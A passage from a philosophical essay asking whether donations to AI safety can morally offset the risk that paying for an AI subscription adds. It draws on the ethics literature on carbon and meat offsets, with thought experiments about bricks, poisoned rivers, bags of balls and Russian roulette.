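Foerster also describes moral triaging, a way to set priorities that doesn't depend on whether offsetting works. He names it after how doctors choose whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. Most people will sacrifice only so much for morality, so he suggests they start with whatever does the most moral good for the least effort or loss of well-being. Suppose someone has slightly more reason to do A than either B or C alone, but A would exhaust them, while they could manage both B and C. They should start with B and C, because together these matter more than A.

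Cancelling the subscription would cost the freelance programmer $160 a year, while a $16 donation would do as much good. She should therefore donate first, and cancel later if she is still willing. Someone who hardly uses ChatGPT should cancel first, since that takes a minute and saves $240.

If morality demands less than this, people may be able to do everything it requires without triaging. They can still triage when choosing among optional good acts. Foerster mentions effective altruists who would rather give more money than donate a kidney, and who plan to consider donating one only when giving still more money would be the greater sacrifice.

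Triaging doesn't excuse anything. If the programmer's subscription was wrong, it stays wrong after she donates, and cancelling it stays on her list even if she never gets that far. One might object that it is wrong for her to plan on failing. Foerster replies that she isn't planning to fail, only limiting the harm if she does, and that she should keep going if she turns out to be willing to do more. An offsetter would consider the matter settled after giving $16, but under triage she would go on to ask what good she could do next.

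## Whether the donation protects the people put at risk

Nina's $240 donation might do more good than her subscription does harm and still leave some people worse off. If it protects the same people her subscription endangers, she can say that nobody has grounds to complain. Most people judge her more harshly if it protects somebody else, because she has then hurt one person and helped another.

Broome thought that carbon offsets protect everyone, because the climate responds only to the total amount of greenhouse gas in the air. *Carbon Offsetting* quotes his conclusion that "if you successfully offset all your emissions, you do no harm by emissions", and therefore no injustice. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, agreed. On Vacchablogga, Foerster compares a carbon offset to mending a car's faulty brakes, which makes driving permissible by removing the danger.

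Meat offsets, by contrast, help animals other than the ones the donor eats. *Can we offset immorality?* (2016) describes this as forcing a trade of harms. *Effective Altruistism and ethical consumerism* points out that MacAskill rejected meat offsetting even when it would reduce animal suffering overall.

### Catching the brick

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson classify offsets by what they do for the victim. Suppose Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it before it lands, he has prevented the harm. If it breaks a bone and he pays her hospital bills, helps around her house and gives her some money, he has compensated her.

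He could instead donate to Steel Toes International, an invented charity that protects bricklayers' feet. This offset is non-compensatory, meaning that it benefits people other than those harmed, and "on-target", meaning that it averts the same kind of injury. A donation to UNICEF would be non-compensatory and "off-target", because it would protect other people from different kinds of harm.

They argue that on standard non-consequentialist theories, which don't judge acts by results alone, dropping the brick can be permissible only if Hiroki catches it. He may well owe Gemma her hospital bills, but paying them doesn't make it permissible to have broken her foot. Helping bricklayers usually doesn't even settle that debt. They take one exception from the philosopher Victor Tadros. If Hiroki has injured Gemma, another man has injured Lena, and each man could help the other's victim more efficiently,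 the men may have to swap debts. Both women then get what they are owed, whereas Gemma does not if Hiroki donates to Steel Toes International.

John and colleagues doubt that Hiroki should protect feet rather than support UNICEF just because protecting feet is more closely related to the harm, since that similarity makes no difference to Gemma. But they think that people who contribute to a kind of harm should show that they oppose it, partly because this encourages others to take it seriously. That would give Nina some reason to choose AI safety over malaria nets, even if her donation did nothing for the people she had endangered.

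### Somebody else's tornado

Broome and MacAskill thought that a carbon offset protects the people put at risk by the emission, like catching the brick before it lands. John and colleagues argue that, because of how weather works, an offset is more like the donation to Steel Toes International, which protects other people.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small disturbances grow into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that small errors in a forecast's large-scale pattern double in about three days, while errors in the positions of individual clouds can double within hours. Several kilograms of carbon dioxide in a different place are probably enough to start this process, though the flap of a butterfly's wings is too weak. A flight over the Atlantic in May sets off one series of changes, and planting trees in the Congo Basin in June sets off another that doesn't cancel it.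 Decades later, storms and droughts strike at different times and places, and kill different people, than they would have if the passenger had stayed at home.

All the harm from emissions comes about indirectly and unpredictably. If that excuses a passenger from responsibility for a typhoon on the other side of the world, John and colleagues argue, then flying without an offset harms nobody either. Elson (2024) describes the same dilemma in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*. If one flight makes no difference to anyone, the passenger has no harm to offset. If one flight can cause a tornado, the offset probably spares somebody other than the tornado's victims.

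A few carbon offsets prevent the original harm. For example, a factory can fit a filter that traps carbon before it leaves the chimney. Stefánsson imagines a driver whose neighbour is about to take the same Sunday drive, at the same speed and in a similar car. If the driver pays the neighbour to stay at home, the emissions are roughly the same, in amount, place and time, as if only the neighbour had driven. Opportunities like this are rare, and online sellers don't offer them.

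### Changing who suffers without raising anyone's risk

A passenger who offsets a flight can still say that nobody's risk of harm increased. This defence is ex ante, meaning it judges acts by the risks people face beforehand. John and colleagues' weather argument is mostly ex post, since it concerns who actually gets hurt.

John and colleagues test the ex ante defence with a mercenary called Carolina, whom a repressive government has sent to kill civilians. She fires several shots almost straight up, aiming so that the bullets will come down on a crowd in about 30 seconds. Then she realises that killing people for money is appalling, so she throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Somebody will put it on, though she has no idea who, and we can suppose that it lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it. Nobody's prospects are worse than before she fired, but she has clearly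 acted wrongly. They think any principled theory that condemns her must also condemn carbon offsets.

The case is less decisive than they suggest, because Carolina is trying to kill people and a passenger isn't. Many non-consequentialists think this difference matters a great deal, whatever the risks. A fairer test would have her fire into the air to celebrate a wedding, knowing where the bullets might land. That still seems wrong, so the case does count against the ex ante defence, but it seems much less horrifying when she doesn't intend to kill anyone.

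Barry and Cullity defend some carbon offsets by distinguishing between changing who gets hurt and worsening someone's prospects. Suppose a bag contains a ball for each of 100 people, and whoever's ball is drawn will be harmed. Shaking the bag just before the draw has a 99% chance of changing the victim but leaves everyone's risk at 1%.

They apply this to three people who live upstream from a town that drinks the river water. Meg goes out in a motor boat that leaks poison, while a machine she has installed removes the same amount from the river. Peg rows, and her oars stir up poison that other boats have left. Meg and Peg may each change who falls ill downstream, but neither raises anybody's risk. Greg takes a motor boat out on Meg's river and runs his machine in a different river. He endangers one town and protects another, and it is hard to see how he could justify this to the first town.

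Stefánsson thinks a person who emits and offsets is like Greg. Barry and Cullity reply that the person is like Meg, because nobody can say in advance which people the flight will hurt and which the offset will spare. They judge risk by the probabilities that the available evidence supports, as we do when we call someone reckless for shooting in a crowded street, even if an expert with perfect information could have predicted a miss. They also point out that pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing delays several drivers and will probably change who eventually has an accident, so hardly anyone could avoid committing an injustice if changing who gets hurt were enough to count as one.

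Stefánsson and Willners responded with an example of two bags of balls, one for choosing somebody to harm and the other for choosing somebody to benefit. Most balls carry a name and the rest are blank. They think there is a strong moral reason not to draw from both bags, since the person harmed will almost never be the one who benefits. Barry and Cullity reply in *Another Shake of the Bag* (2023) that this misses the point of their own example. Drawing from both bags may well harm somebody who would otherwise have been fine, but that doesn't show that it made anyone's prospects worse.

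### Jessica and Alex

Elson also defends carbon offsets, using an example with named victims. A passenger's choice determines which of them a tornado hits.

| The passenger's choice | Jessica, 2027 | Sumaiya, 2057 | Alex, 2087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | Safe | Tornado | Safe |
| Fly without offsetting | Tornado | Safe | Tornado |
| Fly and offset | Tornado | Safe | Safe |

The offset keeps the number of tornadoes at one, but it doesn't protect Jessica. Elson thinks the passenger still does her no injustice. Beforehand, Jessica could reasonably accept a policy of flying and offsetting because it put her at no more risk than if the person flying had stayed at home. She could not accept it if the passenger knew that Jessica would be the victim.

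Elson also denies that there is a natural distribution of tornadoes for the passenger to disturb. He imagines his students playing musical chairs in a room where one of the air-conditioning units above the seats is about to explode. Whether he stops the music now or in 30 seconds affects who gets hurt, but he wrongs nobody either way, provided he doesn't know which unit will explode. Making a bicycle or a heat pump also changes where tornadoes strike, so people who object to offsets for this reason should also object to most ways of cutting emissions.

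Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, doesn't think that not knowing who is harmed helps the passenger. Nobody can compensate Jessica if she can never be identified, which seems to add another injustice. He suggests that people may shift harm from some people to others only when they expect to reduce the total. This would permit heat pumps but not an offset that only equals the emissions. A person who offset twice their emissions might pass this test, though staying at home and buying the same offset would be better still.

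Mintz-Woo's objection about delay is more damaging. A plane emits carbon at once, but a tree takes decades to absorb it, so for some time there is more carbon in the air and more expected harm than if the passenger had stayed at home. Elson had conceded that shifting risk from later people to earlier ones could be unjust by his own standard, like adjusting the air conditioning so that the explosion happened in tomorrow's class. But he argued that staying at home also takes time to reduce emissions, since the plane usually leaves anyway and the airline only cuts flights later. Mintz-Woo replied that airlines change their prices almost instantly when demand changes, which affects what other travellers do.

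In his rejoinder *Carbon Offsets and Concerns about Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) compares a tiny chance that an airline cancels a flight, which would save a lot of carbon now, with a much better chance that somebody plants a tree, which would save a little over many years. He finds it hard to say which saves more over a century. The totals may be hard to compare, but trees are still slower on average, and the people who live through the delay bear the extra risk.

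Barry and Cullity think this remaining harm can be very small. Broome estimated that one person's lifetime emissions would take away about six months of life in total, assuming the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If offsets lag a year behind emissions on average, only about a thousandth of the harm remains, or four hours of life. Barry and Cullity calculate that 50 years of driving, which we allow even for fun, takes about 80 hours of life from American pedestrians under 20 alone.

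Mintz-Woo and Elson also disagree about what counts as doing nothing. Mintz-Woo considers staying at home the default, just as not buying a lottery ticket is the default for someone who can't decide whether to buy one. Elson replies that this is much less clear if the person has set up an automatic weekly purchase. An AI subscription also renews automatically, so by that reasoning paying OpenAI could be Nina's default. But which option is the default can't settle much morally, because otherwise people could excuse almost any payment by setting up a direct debit.

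### Weights on a scale

Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, thinks it is a mistake to look for an offset that prevents harm. In his example, a villain's machine is about to give an innocent person, C, a mildly painful electric shock. The shock will hurt more with more weight on the machine's scale, which now holds seven pounds. A bystander, A, can remove a weight only by adding one of their own or paying a large fee.

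It would be wrong for A to put a one-pound weight on the scale just to avoid carrying it. But suppose A puts on a red one-pound weight and takes off a blue one because A likes blue better. C feels the same shock as if A had walked past, so this seems fine.

Broome would say this is because A did no harm. Deigan disagrees, because the red weight is still on the scale when the machine goes off and adds as much to the pain as any other weight. If I fire a loaded gun, I can still hurt someone even if I have unloaded somebody else's. A also can't claim that the harm served some greater good, since all A gained was a nicer colour. A surgeon can't cut off a patient's right leg to save the left one without permission, even if the surgeon benefits.

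Deigan concludes that the usual rule against doing harm is slightly wrong, and would replace it with a rule against making a harm worse overall. Under his rule, a person may add to a coming harm if they also remove at least as much of it before it happens. In another of his cases, A earns $1,000 by adding 10 milligrams of poison to a well that already contains 100. A then spends $950 on an enzyme that neutralises at least 10 milligrams. The water gives C a headache no worse than it would have been otherwise, and A keeps $50. The freelance programmer's position is similar, since she profits from her subscription and spends some of the gain on an offset.

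Under this rule, preventing one harm doesn't excuse causing a different one. If A stops the villain's machine and then gives C an equally strong shock, C is no worse off, but A has acted wrongly because A's shock is a new harm. Deigan also forbids trading one aspect of a harm for another. Suppose the machine has one scale that sets the shock's strength and another that sets its length. He thinks that without C's consent, A may not move a weight between them to make the shock weaker but longer, even if the result is no worse overall.

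These judgements are plausible, but Deigan can't yet fully explain them. He considers whether A's replacement shock violates C's autonomy, but admits it is unclear why it would do so any more than swapping the weights, since C feels the same pain either way. He also doesn't have a complete account of what an aspect is.

He thinks carbon offsets may pass his test, depending on timing and on which harms count as the same. If climate change is one large harm, a passenger who offsets has replaced one contribution to it with another. But if Jessica's tornado and Alex's are separate harms, the passenger has added to one and removed the other, much like A with the replacement shock.

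In unusual cases, a meat offset could protect the same animals that the purchase puts at risk. Deigan suggests that the harm depends on the demand on particular suppliers at particular times, so a diner could offset a chicken by paying somebody else not to buy one from the same shop that week. The other customer must have been planning to buy the chicken, though, and not just hoping for the payment. A donation to a campaign against cages on other farms wouldn't protect the same animals.

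### If everyone dies

None of these philosophers discusses AI subscriptions, but their tests give a clearer answer for extinction than for carbon or meat. Suppose Nina worries only about AI killing everyone, and her subscription slightly raises the chance of this while her donation lowers it by the same amount. Stefánsson's argument against carbon offsets applies only if the emissions harm different people from those the offset spares. It doesn't apply to Nina, because her donation protects the same people her subscription puts at risk.

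To represent Nina's case, Barry and Cullity's bag would need different balls, for example 100 marked "everyone" and 900 blank. Nina's subscription marks one more ball, and her donation wipes the mark off another. The chance that everyone dies stays at 10%, and no draw can kill Jessica and spare Alex. Nina's donation gives some protection to everyone she endangers, whereas a diner's donation does nothing for the chickens the diner eats.

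This still differs slightly from catching the brick. The ball that Nina marked might come out, in which case she has helped to kill everyone and her donation saved nobody. Or the ball she wiped clean might come out, and everyone survives because of her. She can't know which, so her defence is ex ante, like the carbon buyer's. But she has a better reply to the Mercenary case. John and colleagues object that Carolina makes one civilian safer at another's expense, which non-consequentialists don't usually allow. Nina makes up for the risk to each person by making that same person safer.

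Delay weakens this defence. If her subscription adds risk in 2028 and her donation removes risk in 2031, anyone who dies of something else in between faced the extra danger and got no protection. About 60 million people die each year, so over those three years this affects roughly 2% of the world's population.

Delay also matters more for AI than for carbon. A one-year lag between emitting carbon and offsetting it leaves only a thousandth of the harm in place, because the gas lasts so long. If the risk from a subscription is spread over ten years, a one-year lag leaves about a tenth of it in place, and if AI kills everyone during that year, the donation will have protected nobody. Nina could avoid the lag by donating a year before she subscribes.

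Few subscribers will have done that, and many have been paying for years. Tank argues that people have a duty to offset their past carbon emissions as well as current ones, because old emissions keep doing harm. An AI payment can also keep doing harm if it helped a lab grow. Someone who has paid $20 a month since March 2023 has spent about $900. An offset for this year's $240 doesn't cover the earlier payments, and even a larger donation can't undo the risk people have already faced.

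Deigan's rule needs some adjustment here, because A's weights increase the pain of a shock that is certain to happen, while Nina's payment makes an uncertain disaster more likely. We could extend the rule so that people must not raise the chance of a harm overall. Even then, it might matter which disaster Nina's donation prevents. If she pays OpenAI and funds a group that makes another lab's systems safer, she may be making one catastrophe more likely and another less likely. The victims would be the same, and they probably wouldn't care which company's AI killed them. But Deigan thinks it wrong for A to replace the villain's shock with an identical one, even though C has no reason to care who gives it. Nina can avoid the problem by funding work that would apply to every lab, such as regulation.

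### Sooner or less likely

People who offset their subscriptions worry mainly about speeding up AI development, but many AI safety donations aim to make a catastrophe less likely without delaying it. Such a donation doesn't always cancel out the subscription's effect on each person put at risk.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone at the start of 2037. Millions of subscriptions bring the date forward by a year, to the start of 2036, and donations to alignment research cut the chance to 9%. For a child who would otherwise live until 2096, a 10% chance of losing 59 years becomes a 9% chance of losing 60, so the child gains about half a year of life on average.

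An old man who would have died at the end of 2036 would not have been affected by a catastrophe in 2037. He now has a 9% chance of losing his last year, an expected loss of about a month. The donations have done more good than the subscriptions did harm, but most of that good goes to people with many years left to live. Subscribers who donated this way would be in Greg's position, with the old living on one river and the young on the other.

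More alignment research would only partly help the old man, who would still be worse off than before unless the risk fell to zero. A successful pause might delay the catastrophe by a year, which would put both him and the child back where they were.

Deigan's rule against trading one aspect for another might forbid the exchange even if everyone were the same age. His example makes the rule intuitive, since some people would much rather have a short, sharp shock than a long, mild one, and A has no right to choose for them. The rule is less convincing when applied to the date and probability of a fatal disaster, because both affect how long a person can expect to live. Someone who stood to gain half a year overall would have little reason to complain that the gain came from a lower risk instead of a later date. The old man's complaint is stronger because he loses overall.

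Acceleration also makes extinction more likely by leaving less time to prepare, and a donation that lowers the risk can offset that part of the harm directly. In the earlier toy example, the lost preparation raises the chance of extinction by about 3 in 100 billion. If people have 40 years left to live on average, the expected loss is about 9 person-years. With a 10% chance of extinction, the earlier date adds another 2.3 person-years. A donation to alignment research could therefore offset about four-fifths of the harm in kind, but not the remainder, which comes from the earlier date.

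Leaving 2.3 person-years uncovered is a lot by Barry and Cullity's standard. That is about 20,000 hours of life for one year's subscription, compared with their figure of 80 hours for 50 years of driving. Even a tenth of the subscription figure would be 25 times the driving figure.

### People the donation doesn't reach

A subscription may also contribute to harms unrelated to extinction. A translator loses work to AI models, a pensioner loses their savings to a fraudster who uses one, and a family lives with noise from a new data centre. An alignment donation might prevent some future misuse, but it won't restore the pensioner's savings or reduce the noise from the data centre.

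Elson's defence of offsets is weakest for the family. He assumes that nobody can tell who will bear the harm, but anyone can find out who lives next to a data centre. If those residents face more noise or pollution so that other people can face less risk, Nina is again in Greg's position. The carbon offset for AI users has the same limitation, because removing carbon somewhere else doesn't help the neighbours.

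The translator and the family also benefit from Nina's donation, since they too would die in an extinction. In John and colleagues' terms, this might count as compensation. But lowering the chance of extinction by 3 in 100 billion adds only about 0.04 seconds of expected life for a person with 40 years left. Nina's share of the translator's lost income may be just as small. Deigan still wouldn't let her subtract the benefit from the loss, because losing a job and dying in a catastrophe are different harms.

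She could address these harms separately by supporting a fund for displaced workers or a residents' group near one of OpenAI's data centres. Unless the money reached people affected by her own payments, this would be more like giving to Steel Toes International than paying Gemma's hospital bills. She could also argue, as Maheshwari does in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*, that an incomplete offset is still worth making.

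How much an incomplete offset achieves depends on which harms the subscriber is worried about. If Nina thinks extinction accounts for nearly all the harm her subscription does, an AI safety donation can address most of it. The software engineer who pays Anthropic on and off worries more about environmental and other social harms, so the same donation would do little for the people the engineer has in mind.

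## Reducing risk oneself and stopping others from adding to it

Stefánsson's driver, who pays a neighbour to skip the same Sunday drive, protects exactly the people the driver endangers, which few carbon offsets do as well. Yet Barry and Cullity's (2021) argument implies that this is the wrong kind of offset, because the driver has only stopped someone else from doing harm and then done the same harm.

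Barry and Cullity distinguish sequestering, which removes existing risk, from forestalling, which prevents other people from adding to it. An airline passenger can sequester by paying for trees to absorb the flight's carbon, or forestall by buying other households cleaner cooking stoves so that they emit less. As Barry summarized the view for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), people can successfully offset by sequestering but typically can't by forestalling. This matters to AI subscribers because many of the groups they might support work by slowing the labs down, which is a form of forestalling.

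### Meg, Ned and the river

Barry and Cullity explain the difference using the example of Meg's boating. Her motor boat releases 100 units of toxin into the river, which on average causes one extra cancer death in the town downstream, and her machine removes 100 units.

In another version of the story, the townspeople are worried about their water and pay Meg to extract 100 units. She does, then takes a relaxing boat trip that puts 100 units back. In yet another version, Meg has no machine. Her neighbour Ned is about to take a boat trip that would also release 100 units, so she pays him to stay ashore and goes out herself.

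The river ends up exactly as toxic in each version as it would have been without Meg. Barry and Cullity think that she acts permissibly only when she extracts the toxin without already owing it to the town, so they need more than one way to measure the risk she adds. They use three baselines, each of which is the answer to a different question:

- Standard baseline: how much danger would the town have faced if Meg had done none of this?
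- Moralized baseline: how much would it have faced if she had done only what she already had a duty to do?
- Attributional baseline: how much would it have faced if neither Meg nor the person she stopped had added any?

The table shows how many units of toxin Meg adds, measured from each baseline.

| What Meg does | Standard | Moralized | Attributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats and extracts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
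| Boats and does the extraction the town paid for | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Boats and pays Ned to stay ashore | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Meg must avoid adding excessive risk relative to each of the three baselines, and to a fourth that combines them for mixed cases. If she does, the risk to the town doesn't make her trip wrong. She could still be acting wrongly for another reason, such as failing to help when she easily could.

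### Whose fault is the pollution?

The attributional baseline is the controversial one. Deigan writes that paying others not to buy animal products often seems permissible as an offset, and Elson defends carbon offsets of both kinds. The blog post *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018) suggests that when harm depends only on a global total, people can prevent their own harm by paying others to contribute less.

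*Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (Chappell 2020) goes further and blames the neighbour who was paid not to pollute. In its example, a polluter wants to get rid of a barrel of toxic waste cheaply when she sees her neighbour about to pour his own into the river. She pays him to dispose of it properly, then dumps hers, which ruins a farm downstream. Chappell points out that the farm would have been ruined even without her, whereas without the neighbour she would have found a safe way to dispose of her barrel. She paid to deal with one of the two barrels, while he was unwilling to deal with either.

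Caspar Hare, the philosopher who had given Chappell the puzzle, disagreed in the comments. Suppose someone pulls you out of the sea as a shark approaches, then accepts $10 to throw you back in, and the shark eats you. Your rescuer could say that you would have died anyway if he had never come along, but that is a poor excuse. Chappell agreed about the shark, since people sometimes have a duty to make things better. But he thought the excuse might still work for slight damage spread over many farms, which is more like the harm from carbon emissions. An AI subscription is hard to classify because each subscriber adds only a tiny risk, but of the worst kind of disaster.

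Chappell also imagines a philanthropist who would have paid the neighbour if the polluter hadn't, and is unsure what to think about this case. AI safety donors may often be in the polluter's position, because a large funder might have paid for the same work if they hadn't. Barry and Cullity can condemn the polluter here by the standard baseline, without the attributional one, because the farm would have been fine if she had stayed at home.

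Nina differs from Meg and the polluter in that she pays a company that builds AI rather than building it herself, and the company would carry on without her. Byrne (2022), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, argues that it matters whether you raise the risk that someone will die or the risk that you will kill them. In his example, a gunslinger is determined to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's chance of dying from 50% to 67%. She then steals a bullet, which brings it back to 50%. Byrne thinks Annie hasn't wronged Ben if the gunslinger kills him.

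It would be different if Annie fired into the air herself and stopped somebody else from doing the same. If her bullet came down on Ben, she would have killed him, and preventing the other shot wouldn't excuse that. Byrne thinks the same of boating. If Ben drinks toxin from Annie's boat, she has poisoned him, even if she filtered out as much toxin as she put in.

His best guess at an explanation is that risk of the first kind is like money in a bank account. If a philanthropist pays $1,000 into a charity's account and later hacks in and takes $1,000 out, it makes no sense to ask whose dollars are left. Nina could say something similar if she pays OpenAI and then helps make it more careful.

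She would have more trouble if she paid OpenAI and slowed down Google. Byrne describes two gunslingers who each play Russian roulette with Ben on the same day, using four bullets in an eight-chambered revolver. Annie steals two bullets from one gunslinger and later replaces the other's revolver with a six-chambered one. Ben's chance of surviving both games is still one in four, but Byrne thinks Annie has wronged Ben if the second gunslinger shoots him. Byrne suspects that an offset has to reduce the same danger that the person increased, at about the same time.

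### Berkey's three prices

In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024), Berkey shares the intuition that Meg shouldn't just replace Ned's trip with her own. He thinks this is because she would be using Ned's bad intentions to excuse a trip that benefits only her. If toxin extractors didn't exist, it would be wrong for anyone to go boating, and Ned's willingness to do it anyway can't make it right for Meg.

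But suppose Meg can choose between extracting 100 units for $100 and paying Ned $100 to stay ashore. Barry and Cullity's view implies that paying Ned is just as wrong as it was without an extractor, and for the same reasons. Berkey finds that implausible, because Meg could have gone boating permissibly even if Ned had never planned a trip, so she gains nothing from his wrongdoing. Extracting may still be better, but paying Ned is a much less serious wrong, if it is wrong at all.

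Berkey thinks that paying Ned becomes more objectionable if Ned will stay ashore for $50, even though the town is no worse off than if he had held out for $100. Berkey's explanation is that Meg now saves $50 because her neighbour was about to do something wrong. He expects some readers not to share his reaction, and relies on the explanation instead.

He then adds 1,000 units of toxin that are already in the river, and lets Meg combine the methods.

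| What Meg pays for | Units left in the river | Units she adds, by the attributional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of extraction | 1,100 | 0 |
| $50 to Ned | 1,100 | 100 |
| $50 to Ned and $50 of extraction | 1,050 | 50 |

If Meg spends everything on extraction, she and Ned both go boating and she removes only her own 100 units. If she mixes the methods, Ned stays at home and she removes half of what she releases. The town should clearly prefer the mixture, which costs Meg the same and saves half a life on average. But it is wrong on Barry and Cullity's view, because keeping Ned at home doesn't count towards offsetting her own release, and 50 of her units remain in the water.

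They could fairly reply that Meg is free to do more. For $150 she could extract all 100 units and keep Ned ashore, which would leave only 1,000 units and satisfy every baseline. But if she is willing to spend only $100, she would still have to choose the option that leaves more poison in the town's water.

Berkey's own rule is that people must spend at least as much on offsetting as it would cost to remove all the risk they add. They should spend it on whatever combination of removal and prevention leaves the people at risk safest. Meg therefore has to spend $100 on the mixture.

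### The price if everybody offset

Berkey's rule requires people to pay much more when he applies it to carbon. If it is wrong for Meg to save money because Ned plans to do wrong, she also shouldn't save money because other people have already done wrong. Berkey assumes for the sake of argument that it is wrong to produce luxury emissions, which are those beyond what people's basic needs require, without offsetting them. Most people who produce them don't offset them, which leaves the cheapest projects available to the few who do. A conscientious passenger therefore pays less because other people have acted wrongly.

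Suppose ten people go boating, and the toxin gets harder to remove as the water gets cleaner. Removing the first 100 units costs $100, the next 100 costs $200, and so on up to $1,000. Meg would pay $100 if she were the only one extracting, but $1,000 if all ten boaters hired a firm that charged everyone the cost of removing the last 100 units. Berkey thinks she should pay what removal would cost if everybody did their part. He allows that people would probably boat less if they had to pay for removal, so the price wouldn't rise quite so far.

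Dickens's method comes close to this, because each customer pays a share of the cost of offsetting the whole industry. The ten boaters would then pay $5,500 between them, or $550 each, less than the $1,000 but far more than Meg would pay today. A subscriber could instead donate enough to raise safety spending by the same percentage that the subscription raises AI spending, but that donation would be tiny, mostly because so few people fund safety. On Berkey's view, a subscriber who relies on that figure is profiting from other people's failure to fund safety.

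The two approaches still differ in two ways, one of which lowers Berkey's price while the other raises it. Under the whole-industry method, Nina pays for both her subscription and the investment it attracts. If everybody offset, investors would pay for their own share, and with the assumptions that gave $102 a year, Nina's would fall to about $41. But that calculation also assumed that some of the money would go to policy and advocacy, whereas Berkey bases his price on removal alone. If even a hundred times today's budget for alignment research couldn't make AI safe, removal would cost more than any of these figures.

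A subscriber owes the higher price only if it is wrong for others not to offset. Ladish didn't blame small users for donating nothing. He could therefore accept Berkey's principle and still pay today's price, because on his view there is little wrongdoing to profit from.

### Research, advocacy and laws

These philosophers wrote about pollution, and applying their views to AI safety takes some guesswork. Research that makes AI systems safer is the closest thing to Meg's machine, because it removes some of the danger from what the labs continue to build.

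The cooking stoves make this less clear. A household with a better stove also continues to cook, and Barry and Cullity call that forestalling because the smoke never enters the air. A lab that avoids building a dangerous model by adopting a better training method is in much the same position. Strictly speaking, only work on systems that already exist, such as finding and repairing a flaw in a model people are using, removes existing risk. Most of the danger that worries Nina comes from systems nobody has built yet. If she wants to treat a gift to alignment research as removal, she has to compare that danger to toxin already on its way downstream.

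Advocacy that slows a rival lab is much more like paying Ned. Suppose Nina pays OpenAI and supports a campaign that delays one of Google's data centres. Even if the industry moves no faster overall, she has helped one company do what she stopped another from doing. Barry and Cullity would give her no credit for the delay. Berkey might give her credit, as long as she spent what full removal would cost and the campaign did more for people's safety than anything else the money could buy.

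A campaign to slow down OpenAI itself seems easier to defend. If Nina bought fuel for Ned's boat and then talked him out of burning it, it would be strange to deny her credit because Ned was driving. She would be undoing her own contribution, without relying on anyone else's wrongdoing.

Laws that bind every lab are hard to classify. They may stop labs from training dangerous models, which is forestalling, but may also help governments find and shut down systems already running. They also restrain both the company Nina pays and its rivals, so she isn't simply swapping one lab's risk for another's.

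Suppose Meg and nine other boaters on the river each release 100 units of poison, and she pays for a successful campaign to halve what every boat may discharge. The total falls to 500 units. It would have been 900 if she had neither gone boating nor campaigned. The attributional baseline, however, counts only 450 units from the other nine boats, so Meg has added 50 and fails to offset. Yet the town hardly seems to have a complaint against her, since she removed nearly half of the poison from its water. Berkey's view does better, because it lets Meg offset through the campaign as long as the campaign cost her at least as much as extracting her own 50 units would have.

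Meg's campaign was also unusually simple because she alone made it succeed. *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed* (Kaplan, 2024) describes three people whose joint effort spares one animal from factory farming. The effort would fail if any one of them dropped out, so each can truthfully claim to have made the difference. If each then counts the spared animal as an offset for one they ate, together they have offset three animals by sparing one.

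Kaplan suggests using the Shapley value instead, which credits each participant with the average amount they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. Here each person would get a third. If eight people or groups could each have blocked a project, a donor who is one of them gets an eighth of the credit and has to give about eight times as much. In AI policy, these groups might include legislators, other funders and campaigners.

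Chappell replied that donors can keep counting the difference they make if they count all of it, including its effect on what other people do. If two of the three each eat another animal because they think they have offset it, the third person's help has spared one animal but led to two others being eaten. Nina therefore needs to worry about sharing credit only if other people will do less good, or more harm, because they claim the same law as their own offset. This is unlikely for now because so few people offset AI subscriptions.

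### If nothing can remove the danger

Meg has an extractor that works. If Dickens's doubts about alignment research are right, Nina may have no equivalent. On Barry and Cullity's view, she then couldn't offset her contribution to the risk, however many campaigns she funded. Berkey would agree, because if nobody can remove the risk, Nina can't pay to have it removed.

Offsetting is harder when the method might not work. Suppose $16 of research would offset her subscription if the research succeeded, but it has only a one in ten chance of succeeding. She would have to give $160 to offset the harm on average, or $1,600 if the chance were one in a hundred. The less reliable the method is, the more Berkey's required donation works like a ban on subscribing.

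The Stockholm Environment Institute discusses a similar problem with carbon in *Should carbon offsets only include removing CO2 from the atmosphere?*. It expects removal to be the only suitable offset by the middle of the century, if the world has by then cut all the emissions it can. It opposes requiring removal today, partly because trees and other natural methods are less reliable than some other offsets. AI donors have a comparable reason to support campaigns while nobody knows how to make powerful systems safe. But Nina could fund campaigns just as well without a subscription, so this reason doesn't show that funding one excuses subscribing.

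She might not need an excuse if her subscription does very little harm. In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill argues that his lifetime emissions are permissible even without an offset, because they shorten other people's lives by only about six months in total and avoiding them would mean giving up flying, driving and much else he cares about. By contrast, he thinks a boat trip that causes one death on average is wrong, because the boater could easily have fun another way.

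Nina's subscription probably falls between these. By the toy estimates, a year of it does between 0.5 and 46 times as much harm as Hill's lifetime emissions. Cancelling it is a much smaller sacrifice than the one he has in mind, so she can use his defence only if the harm is near the bottom of that range.

### Gifts the donor already owed

The moralized baseline is the easiest of the three to apply to AI. An alignment researcher paid to make AI safer is like the boater whom the town has paid to extract toxin. She can't offset her subscription with work she has already agreed to do. If ChatGPT helps her do more than her contract requires, the extra work may count as an offset.

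Nina's next gifts likewise count first toward any offset she still owes for past subscriptions. A general duty to give a tenth of her income to charity is less straightforward, because it doesn't require her to reduce the risk from AI in particular. Under the moralized baseline, she might therefore be able to count $240 of that giving as an offset, but the gift would still have to be additional and not come at the expense of another charity.

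Hill thinks the moralized baseline causes a much deeper problem. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves other people's bullets in mid-air. Someone fires it recklessly next to a crowd to see how it works, with the switch on just long enough to save one person for each person they kill. This is plainly wrong, but the shooter passes both the standard baseline, because as many people die as would have died anyway, and the attributional one, because the other bullets were already in the air.

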